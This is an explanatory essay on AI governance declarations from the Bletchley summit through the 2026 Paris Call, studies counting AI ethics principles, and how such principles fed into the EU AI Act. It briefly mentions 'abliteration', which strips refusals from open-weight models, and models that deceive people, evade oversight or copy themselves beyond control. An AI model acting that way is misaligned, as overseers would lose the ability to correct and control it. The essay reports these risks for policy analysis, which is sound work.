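The British government told reporters that the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", BusinessCloud reported. It also said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. On that account, Britain refused to sign because the statement was too weak on security, whereas Vance was warning against excessive concern with safety.

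Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. The prime minister's spokesperson denied knowing the American reasons. Britain also said it would only sign what was in its national interest, an explanation consistent with almost any motive. BusinessCloud noted that the Labour government had dropped its predecessor's caution and put AI at the centre of its plans, so ministers may have had commercial reasons to avoid annoying the United States. But Britain's complaint about security was not an obvious pretext, because the text did contain less about dangerous capabilities than the two previous summit texts.

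Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the BBC that Britain could lose its credibility on safe AI by refusing to sign. The refusal did look bad, because Britain had started the summits and was now missing from the list of signatories. Still, a government that wants stronger commitments has some reason not to endorse weak ones.

### New Delhi: wide support for voluntary measures

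The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration from India's February 2026 summit, resolving the problem of missing signatures. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy could accept its text.

The Indian summit's declaration required very little of its endorsers. The organisers arranged the summit around seven themes, which they called "chakras", ranging from access to computing resources to the use of AI in science. On the theme of secure and trusted AI, the endorsers supported voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, did not require testing before release and did not say what should happen to a model that failed a test. The companies' Seoul commitments were stricter on all three points.

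In New Delhi, companies made separate pledges on publishing statistics about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These measures could help users in countries that developers tend to neglect, but they don't address the severe risks that the companies had promised in Seoul to manage.

The United States endorsed the declaration without changing its policy. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could hold that position and still endorse the declaration because the declaration governed so little.

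CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, reacted with a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The group predicted that companies and states would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors, to establish common red lines and check that everyone respected them. CeSIA admitted that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thought some verification methods would carry over.

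### September 2026: the Call for Control

Seven months later, a group of governments moved in that direction with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. The copy published by Finland's president has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day, perhaps because he counted Finland twice.

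The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

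The demand for "mandatory" testing is ambiguous because the leaders addressed it to companies, as part of the "transparent safety protocols" that companies should develop. A company can change the rules it sets for itself. Governments would have to legislate to make testing compulsory for everyone, and the signatories did not promise to do so. They also proposed a new institution, but asked UN members only to "explore" creating it.

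The leaders were making demands of companies, none of which signed, and the country where most of those companies are based did not join either. Britain and France also stayed out. Britain's absence is puzzling because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc also reported. In France, Le Monde Informatique put the country's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

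In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to that week's appeals at the United Nations on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which supports stricter rules. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

### November 2026: the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France invited the companies instead. His guest list for 9 November included practitioners, researchers and industry figures, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). About 50 people took part, many by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, Stanciuc reported. Macron announced afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but the United States took part and did not sign.

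The two autumn texts cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Political leaders only | Governments, companies and civil society bodies |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | No explicit requirement |
| Outside evaluation | Independent, with "sufficient access" | Companies support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
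| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Rapid alerts and stronger reporting arrangements |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | None |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Cooperation through existing networks |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Companies build in ways to shut down models, including during training |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels |

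The promise on outside evaluation is heavily qualified. Besides the words in the table, the full sentence in the Government.nl copy has a second "as appropriate" and the condition that evaluation be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside testers a few days with a finished model could argue that this is its existing practice and continue to do so.

Elsewhere in the Paris Call, the signatories made a firmer commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, together with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The commitment is not qualified by "where appropriate", but how much it requires depends on which standards the authorities have set. It is also hard to reconcile with the weaker promise that developers made for themselves, so a company and a regulator who disagreed about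 outside testing could each quote the Paris Call in support.

The passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, was probably another compromise. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, for instance by "abliteration", which edits the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. The signatories included Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which release open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which distributes them. Macron could have lost several European signatures if the sentence had been stricter.

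The clearest gain is the shutdown promise, in which developers committed to mechanisms for stopping models within their control, even during training and internal use. The Call for Control demanded testing before deployment, but such testing could miss a model that causes harm inside the company before its release.

### Who signed the Paris Call

The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada published the earlier list with a note that the statement remained open and updates were under way. This would explain why the list Government.nl posted the next morning has three more governments, so the later list is the better guide to which governments signed. The nine governments on it are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

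Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list. It may have withdrawn, or the Dutch list may be incomplete, since it also leaves out all the civil society signatories. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc still counted Sakana among the signatories. The count is therefore nine governments and nine companies, with Sakana probably a tenth company. The four civil society signatories on the Canadian list are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute.

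The lists of signatories only partly support the idea that softer wording attracts more governments. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call after staying out of the Call for Control, as that idea would predict. But 15 of the 20 countries that backed the Call for Control in September, including Germany, Spain and Australia, are not on the Paris Call's list from November. They are very unlikely to have found the Paris Call too strict on testing. Perhaps Macron did not invite them all, or they saw no need to sign twice in seven weeks. A short list can therefore result from a small meeting as well as from objections to the text.

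### Is a weaker text with companies worth having?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA thought the Paris Call was too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk and no deadlines, and the text provides no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. CeSIA had made the same objection to the New Delhi text, which was considerably less specific.

CeSIA had recently asked for something much stronger. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), released during the UN General Assembly in September, CeSIA, AI Safety Connect and a third allied organisation urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The Paris signatories mentioned loss of control as a risk to evaluate but did not restrict self-improvement. When a government offered the weaker Paris Call, AI Safety Connect signed it, but CeSIA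 responded differently.

The case for signing starts with the fact that companies control the models. They decide when to start training, what to test and whom to admit, and a declaration by governments does not change this until it becomes law. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, whose government refused to sign. The Paris Call therefore has promises from three developers, whereas the Call for Control could only make demands of them.

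Employees, customers and journalists can also hold a company to the commitments it signed. This works for the shutdown promise, since a developer either has a shutdown mechanism or does not, but it works badly for the promise of outside evaluation, because a company accused of breaking it can reply that testing was not appropriate in that case.

CeSIA's deeper worry is that a weak text will take the place of a strong one, because officials who think the Paris Call has dealt with frontier AI may put less effort into binding rules. But leaders can pursue both, and those of Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. The more immediate problem is that Google and Meta did not sign even the weaker one. Stricter wording would probably not have persuaded them, and a voluntary text cannot bind companies that do not sign it.

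## What comparing the texts shows about agreement and hidden disagreement

Detailed drafting records exist for only a few AI principle statements. For the rest, researchers have mostly had to work from the finished documents, and since 2019 several teams have counted which principles recur in them. These counts are the main evidence for a global consensus on AI ethics. They show that certain words are popular almost everywhere, but not that the people who use them want the same thing.

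### The main counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, each document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. They marked passages by hand with codes such as "explainability" or "redress" and grouped the codes under 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. Of the other six, beneficence came closest to half, at 49%, ahead of freedom and autonomy at 40% and trust at 33%. Sustainability, dignity and solidarity each appeared in fewer than a fifth of the documents.

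Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines (22 in the 2020 journal version) that he judged relevant to the international debate. He left out most national documents and company policies but kept the well-known lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM. He used a stricter test, counting an issue only if a document spent at least one paragraph on it, unless the document was very short.

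Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Corrêa and colleagues' *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) has the largest of the four samples, with 200 documents from 37 countries, also coded by hand. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* gives the shares for the five most common principles in that sample.

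| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | *Worldwide AI Ethics* (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 81% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Safety, security or avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% | 68.5% |

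All four studies found the same five principles in most documents. The exact percentages are much less reliable. For example, the share of documents that include privacy ranges from 56% to 97%. Some of this variation comes from the choice of documents and some from the choice of categories. In an extreme case, Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in 7% of their documents, while Hagendorff found it in 48% of his. But Hagendorff counted "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" as one issue, whereas Jobin and colleagues put inclusion under justice. Neither figure is wrong, but they are poor evidence of how many organisations care about solidarity.

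### Whose documents the researchers counted

The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample, or 40%. No African or South American country had a document of its own, and the researchers also noted the weak representation of Central America and Central Asia. Their list contains nothing from China. They searched for documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which made some of these gaps likely. Hagendorff did include the Beijing AI Principles, because he wanted the three largest AI "superpowers" in his sample. Corrêa's team read documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so their sample could include Chinese or Arabic texts only in translation.

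Most of the documents are also not negotiated statements. Companies issued 19 of the 84, government agencies issued 18, and a federation of trade unions issued one. Only four came from initiatives that crossed these categories. The 84 include principles from the Finnish bank OP Group and a report by the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. Both organisations can support privacy without having negotiated with each other over what it requires. The counts therefore measure how similar the published lists are, not whether the parties could agree on a common one.

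The documents are also not independent of one another. Hagendorff's 21 entries include three annual reports by the AI Now Institute and two editions of the same IEEE document. Drafters also read each other's work, as the EU's expert group did with the Asilomar and Montreal texts. If ten groups copy a principle from an eleventh, a count will show eleven supporters, even though only one group arrived at the principle independently.

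### Comparisons from 2026

These early studies predate the summit declarations and, in most cases, the spread of chatbots. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand. The team also ran all 13 through BERTopic, a program that groups related sentences and lists each group's typical words, and two team members then labelled the groups. Together, the two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes.

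A program like this makes it practical to compare much larger collections without skipping paragraphs. But it sorts sentences by subject, so it could easily group a sentence asking companies to publish their source code with one asking them to publish a summary. The sample is also narrow. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, and of the other five, the G20 text follows the OECD's. The sample includes none of the summit declarations from Bletchley onwards.

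Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, studied documents of another kind. They coded 74 national AI strategies, in which governments describe their own plans. For each strategy they recorded whether an item was present or absent:

- Support for national AI research appears in 71 strategies.
- Ethical use of AI appears in 68.
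- Becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59.
- Human rights are a goal in 23.
- Public consultation, and a focus on laws and regulation, each appear in fewer than 30.

The researchers call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence". Governments adopt the same general language about ethics but differ on the measures that would put it into practice. The gap is most striking for human rights. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a Recommendation based on them in 2021, yet fewer than a third of the strategies make them a goal. The comparison is a little unfair, since nearly half of the strategies date from 2020 or earlier, before the Recommendation was adopted. The sample also includes only strategies available in English, and it can count a country more than once if that country updated its strategy.

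### One word, several demands

Jobin and colleagues found that issuers differed in how they interpreted each principle, why they valued it, whom they applied it to and how they thought it should be carried out. The researchers were careful not to treat their numbers as proof of consensus.

Transparency, for example, was the most popular principle in their sample, but issuers wanted developers to disclose different things, including the use of AI, the source code, the data, the system's limitations and who was responsible for it. These differences partly reflected the issuers' interests. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company that explains its system in a blog post and a regulator who wants to inspect the code can both sign a statement in favour of transparency, then disagree when the regulator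 asks for the code.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes three things that are called transparency but fall under different rules. One is whether people can interpret how a model works. That has little to do with telling customers that they are talking to a machine, which a company can do without understanding the model.

Definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose a bank could predict perfectly who would repay a loan, and that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 40 of 100 in another. If the bank lends to exactly those who would repay, it approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To approve half of each group, it would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. Some people think fairness means approving exactly those who would repay, whichever group they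 belong to, and others think it means approving both groups at equal rates. Even with perfect predictions, the bank cannot do both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that neither the OECD principles nor the EU's AI Act chooses a criterion.

The coding can add to the appearance of agreement. Jobin and colleagues' category for justice and fairness covers 16 codes, from "diversity" to "remedy", so a call for a more diverse workforce and a call for a legal right to appeal count as support for the same principle. Documents that contradict each other can also be counted as agreeing. Most of the documents that discuss trust treat it as something to build, but one that warns against trusting AI too much counts toward the same total. Under responsibility, some issuers suggested holding AI systems accountable in a human-like way, while others insisted that only humans could be responsible.

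Hagendorff gave a less flattering explanation for why principles such as privacy, fairness and accountability are so common, which is that engineers already had technical fixes for them or could develop them. Principles that would leave a company with less money or power were rare. Only two of his 21 guidelines covered the protection of whistleblowers, and one covered hidden burdens such as energy use and the labour of people who label data. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, since engineers may also have built tools for fairness and privacy because people were already worried about them.

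### Is vague agreement worth having?

Jess Whittlestone and colleagues made the best-known case against general principles in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). They argued that hardly anybody opposes fairness or privacy, so agreeing on them rules out very little. Practical decisions become difficult when two principles conflict, and a list that does not help people resolve the conflict leaves them without guidance when they most need it. They wanted the debate to focus on these conflicts, such as between using personal data to improve a service and respecting people's privacy.

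Jobin and colleagues' study contains a similar case. Developers may want larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but individuals should have more control over their data, including the power to withhold it, to protect their privacy. If members of a minority withhold their data, the system may work worse for that minority. A developer who has promised both fairness and privacy can't use that promise to decide which to give up.

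The EU's expert group tried to address conflicts between principles. Its guidelines instruct developers to document their trade-offs and exempt a few rights from any balancing. This leaves developers to resolve most conflicts case by case, but a fixed ranking of principles might be worse. Privacy probably should not have the same weight against medical research as against advertising, and no drafter can foresee every such case. Whittlestone's argument is strongest against texts that neither require trade-offs to be documented nor exempt any rights from them, as was true of most of the short lists of 2017 and 2018.

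The usual reply is that parties who cannot agree on everything may still achieve something together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) based their version on the "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law in which people settle a practical question and leave their deeper disagreements aside. Stix and Maas thought it suitable when the underlying dispute looks impossible to resolve soon and the shared problem is urgent. They gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

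Charlotte Stix and her co-author were writing about two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about more advanced AI. They warned that if the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers might treat both as interest groups and listen to neither. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group when she wrote the article, so she had practical experience of such quarrels and perhaps a professional reason to value compromise.

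Stix and Maas's argument supports some statements much better than others, because an incompletely theorized agreement is vague about reasons and fairly clear about actions. For example, they credit scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s with laying the groundwork for the 1972 treaty, partly because those scientists kept a high level of consensus on "concrete policy goals". In many AI principles, by contrast, the signatories agree on the value, and often on the reason for it, but leave open what anyone should do. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms is closer to what Stix and Maas had in mind, since a company can build one whether it fears rogue AI or ordinary software faults.

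The summits give some support to a weaker defence of vague texts, that they at least keep people talking. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), the same 28 participants who met at Bletchley met again for Seoul, where the ministers' text was more specific about dangerous capabilities. But the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration were less specific than the Seoul text. Continued meetings gave governments the chance to make a vague agreement precise, but they only sometimes did so.

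### Six ways to hide a dispute

A disagreement can disappear from a text, or nearly disappear, in several ways:

- Deletion: the EU's expert group replaced its list of red lines with "critical concerns" before the public saw a draft.
- A footnote: the same group reduced its dispute over artificial general intelligence to a note that some people take it seriously and many do not.
- A hedge: under the Paris Call, companies support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
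- An undefined term: the companies that signed in Seoul promised to keep risks below an "intolerable" level, which each defines for itself.
- A reservation outside the text: Russia's objections to UNESCO's Recommendation are in the rapporteur's report, not in the Recommendation.
- A missing signature: China signed at Bletchley and at Paris in 2025 but not the Seoul Declaration in between, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts.

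A host can also put a disputed issue in a separate document that fewer parties sign, as Britain did at Bletchley with the statement on testing new models.

Hedges, footnotes and undefined terms in a finished text can show where drafters disagreed, but a coder who records only whether each principle is present will miss them. A researcher also needs earlier drafts to find deletions, minutes to find reservations, and a list of who was invited to interpret a missing signature. Content analysis is therefore best at detecting disputes that left visible traces in the final text.

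### Loss of control, from Asilomar to the Paris Call

The treatment of one subject over nearly ten years shows how much a count of principles can miss. The main texts deal with loss of control over advanced AI, or avoid it, in very different words:

| Text | Words used | The problem they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | "strict safety and control measures" | AI improves or copies itself and grows rapidly in power |
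| EU guidelines, 2019 | "some" and "many", in a footnote | None; the experts disagreed on whether such systems were realistic |
| OECD, 2019 | "robust, secure and safe" | Unsafe systems in general |
| UNESCO, 2021 | "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans" | People hand over decisions they should keep |
| Bletchley, 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | A model does not do what people intended |
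| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "evade human oversight" | A model deceives people or copies itself without permission |
| Paris summit, 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Unsafe systems in general |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "voluntary" | Security and trust in general |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Companies release powerful models without adequate checks |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "loss of control" | A model becomes more autonomous or does not share its developers' aims |

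A study with a category for human control could count nearly half of these texts as agreeing. Fjeld and colleagues used such a category and found it in 69% of their documents, and Hagendorff found human oversight, control or auditing in 12 of his 21. But UNESCO's member states wrote about control that people choose to give up, for instance when an official lets software decide a benefit claim, while the ministers in Seoul wrote about control that people lose when a model deceives them. A government could address the first problem without addressing the second.

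Coders can also overlook a subject entirely. Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats or malevolent artificial general intelligence. Yet his sample included the Asilomar principles, which call for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks, and OpenAI's Charter, which is mainly about making artificial general intelligence safe. His rule against counting isolated mentions does not explain the omission, because he made an exception for short texts, and by his own count the Asilomar principles are 646 words long.

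The wording softened after the Asilomar Principles and became firmer again in 2026. The Principles, written by researchers, used "must" and "strict" about systems that did not exist. Governments then avoided the subject or described it more softly, came close to Asilomar's firmness in Seoul, and moved away from it again in Paris and New Delhi. The hosts' priorities explain part of this pattern, and the incidents behind the September Call probably explain its firmer wording. The United States and China signed neither of the two autumn texts, so the firmer language doesn't mean that all the major AI powers accepted it.

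Even the Paris Call leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In the version published by Government.nl, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", but they do not define the phrase. The "or" also allows a signatory to accept the sentence out of concern about autonomy, even if they doubt that models can be misaligned (pursue aims their developers did not intend). The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious "AI control incidents" and of agreeing on how to classify incidents, which suggests they had not yet settled what would count as one.

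The shutdown promise has a similar gap, because it covers only models within the developers' control. That limit is reasonable for open-weight models, which a developer cannot switch off on other people's computers. But a developer could argue that it also excludes a model that has copied itself to somebody else's servers, even though that would be the clearest case of lost control.

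## Legislation: which wording and duties can be traced to the statements

The signatories of the Paris Call could leave "loss of control" undefined because no court will have to apply the phrase. Legislators, however, must specify which systems a law covers, who has to act and who can be punished, and they often borrow the wording from an existing text. If the principle statements influenced legislation, some of their wording or demands should appear in the laws.

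### How to trace a law to a statement

Four kinds of evidence can connect a law to an earlier statement:

- Order in time: the statement was public before lawmakers settled the passage in question.
- Wording: the two texts share a phrase or list that two sets of drafters are unlikely to have invented separately.
- Citation: the law, or an official document explaining it, names the statement.
- People: the same officials or experts worked on both.

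Copied wording is better evidence than timing or citation, but drafters copy often. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, compared influential legal definitions of AI and drew on conversations with legislative staff. They found the same definitions, reused whole or with slight changes, in laws with very different goals. A copied definition therefore shows which text a drafter had available, but it is much weaker evidence of what the drafter wanted the law to do.

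The scale of influence runs from citation (the first level) to a changed decision (the fourth). A good rival source can lower a case's grade on this scale even if the case passes all four tests.

### The OECD's definition of AI

Lawmakers have probably copied the OECD's definition of an AI system more often than anything else in the statements. The OECD adopted it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. Dividing it into parts shows who used which words first:

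| Text | Objectives | Does the system "infer"? | Is "content" an output? | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | No | No | "real or virtual" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | "human-defined" | Only as "model inference" | No | "real or virtual" |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | "human-defined" | No | Yes | Those the system interacts with |
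| EU governments' position, December 2022 | "a given set" | Yes | Yes | Those the system interacts with |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No | No | "physical or virtual" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | Yes | "physical or virtual" |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | Yes | "physical or virtual" |
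| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | Yes | "physical or virtual" |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | Yes | "physical or virtual" |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | No list of outputs | "physical or virtual" |

A 2021 US law repeats the main sentence of the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word, then adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn the perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options. The longer "OECD 2019" definition that Goos and Savona quote describes the same functions, so Congress may have copied those as well. Presidents Biden and Trump put the American version into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, but Congress had not done the same by the time Adams and colleagues' book came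 out, and one contributor, Nathan Walker, urged Congress to update its definition.

The EU and the OECD probably borrowed wording from each other. The European Commission's proposal took "human-defined objectives" from the OECD, but it listed content among the outputs two and a half years before the OECD did. In 2022, EU governments wrote of systems that infer, and the European Parliament chose "explicit or implicit" objectives and "physical" environments five months before the OECD's revision. The Commission takes part in the OECD's work, so the EU drafters may have been following an unpublished OECD revision.

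The complete clause "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD. The OECD adopted it in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal, and the same clause appears in the final Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's wording matches this 2023 revision, although one entry in Adams and colleagues' book lists the Act as a user of the OECD's 2019 definition. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, EU lawmakers wrote that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" (European Commission, *Recital 12*).

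The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024. On the same day, Colorado's governor signed a state law that also uses the revised definition but omits its sentence on autonomy.

A definition determines what a law covers but not what anyone must do, and these laws require different things. Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, and the state had postponed it by early 2026. *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025) notes that the EU's Act and the convention are both presented as based on principles and risk. But *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty's negotiating documents, concludes that the level of protection fell during the talks.

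The wording can still matter for borderline systems. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who contributed to Adams and colleagues' book, argued that the revised wording covers a traditional weather forecasting system, which few people call AI, and may miss rule-based programs that infer nothing. A credit-scoring system, by contrast, would count under every version in the table. The OECD definition therefore clearly reaches the second level, copied wording. It may also have helped EU institutions settle their dispute over scope, but they had three workable definitions of their own.

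None of these laws uses UNESCO's description of AI as "information-processing technologies", although far more governments support UNESCO's Recommendation than the OECD's. The OECD's shorter definition was more useful to drafters, and governments that had already adopted it had a reason to reuse it.

### Seven requirements become duties

The EU expert group's guidelines have a better-documented path into law. The AI Act's main obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission wrote in the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal for the Act that the requirements for these systems were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines", which more than 350 organisations had piloted.

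| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in the final AI Act | What the Act leaves out or leaves to other law |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it (Article 14) | A general duty to protect human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Little |
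| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training and test data (Article 10) | Most of privacy |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86) | A duty to build models that people can interpret |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of data for bias (Article 10); a rights assessment by some users (Article 27) | Diverse design teams; a separate ban on discrimination |
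| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | Any specific duty for high-risk systems |
| Accountability | Quality management, conformity checks and fines (Articles 17, 43 and 99) | Little |

In *AIA in-depth #3b*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the expert group, compared the guidelines with the 2021 proposal and listed six requirements missing from the proposal: human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, environmental well-being and societal well-being. Parliament later obtained the right to an explanation and the rights assessment, which partly filled two of these gaps.

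The selection makes sense because the Act is largely a product safety law, under which a company checks a system against requirements before selling it. A company can test whether a system is accurate or keeps logs much more easily than it can certify that the system is good for society.

All four tests support the link between the guidelines and the Act. The guidelines came first, and their seven headings correspond to articles of the Act. *Recital 27* names the guidelines and lists all seven headings, and *Recital 7* states that the high-risk rules should take the guidelines into account. The European Commission department that ran the expert group also prepared the proposal for the Act.

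The Commission had a reason to emphasise that the requirements came from the guidelines, because a law based on wide consultation is easier to defend. In the same memorandum it called the requirements already standard practice for many diligent operators and "largely consistent" with other international recommendations, so it could have compiled a similar list without the group. The law's two categories of high-risk system, its conformity checks and its fines draw more on product safety law than on the guidelines. But the guidelines probably changed some decisions about what the duties cover, which puts them between the second and fourth levels. The evidence that they influenced a binding law is stronger than for any other statement.

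### What happened to the deleted red lines

The four red lines that Thomas Metzinger remembered proposing, and that the group rewrote as "critical concerns", met different fates in the Act:

| Proposed red line | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned for companies as well as authorities, where it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment. |
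| Automated facial recognition | Police may not identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. Nobody may build recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. |
| AI systems in disguise | Allowed in principle, but people must learn that they are dealing with a machine unless it is obvious. |

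The AI Act's ban on social scoring is the closest match. The expert group had asked for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals in its policy recommendations of June 2019, less than three months after publishing guidelines that contained no bans. Its members were apparently more willing to recommend a ban to lawmakers than to include one in voluntary guidelines. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities, and the final Act extended the ban to companies.

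The group identified subjects that legislators later thought deserved a ban, but there is little evidence that Metzinger's list caused the bans. Members of the European Parliament and digital rights groups campaigned against facial recognition for years, and China's experiments with social credit had made scoring notorious.

Legislators can also ban uses of AI without relying on a principle statement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The stated reason for the ban on intimate images is the spread of "nudification" apps.

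### Did the guidelines delay the law?

Metzinger's charge of ethics washing requires lawmakers to have held back while the ethical debate continued. The later dates allow a partial test.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. During that time it published a White Paper, received 1,215 contributions to a public consultation and had to rewrite its impact assessment because an internal review board gave the first version a negative opinion. A law this broad would have needed most of these steps even without the expert group.

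In its impact assessment, the Commission considered a law that would only have set up a voluntary labelling scheme. It rejected this option in favour of binding requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. This counts against the idea that the guidelines had satisfied officials' wish to act. The guidelines could still have delayed legislation for a while, since the Commission missed its president's 100-day target.

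The longer delays came later. Parliament and governments took more than three years to turn the proposal into law. Then, in July 2026, they postponed the high-risk duties:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring; a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which the Omnibus later softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
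| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including telling people that they are dealing with a machine; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans on sexual images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
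| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

As of December 2026, the duties most influenced by the expert group do not yet apply. They will take effect more than eight and a half years after the guidelines came out.

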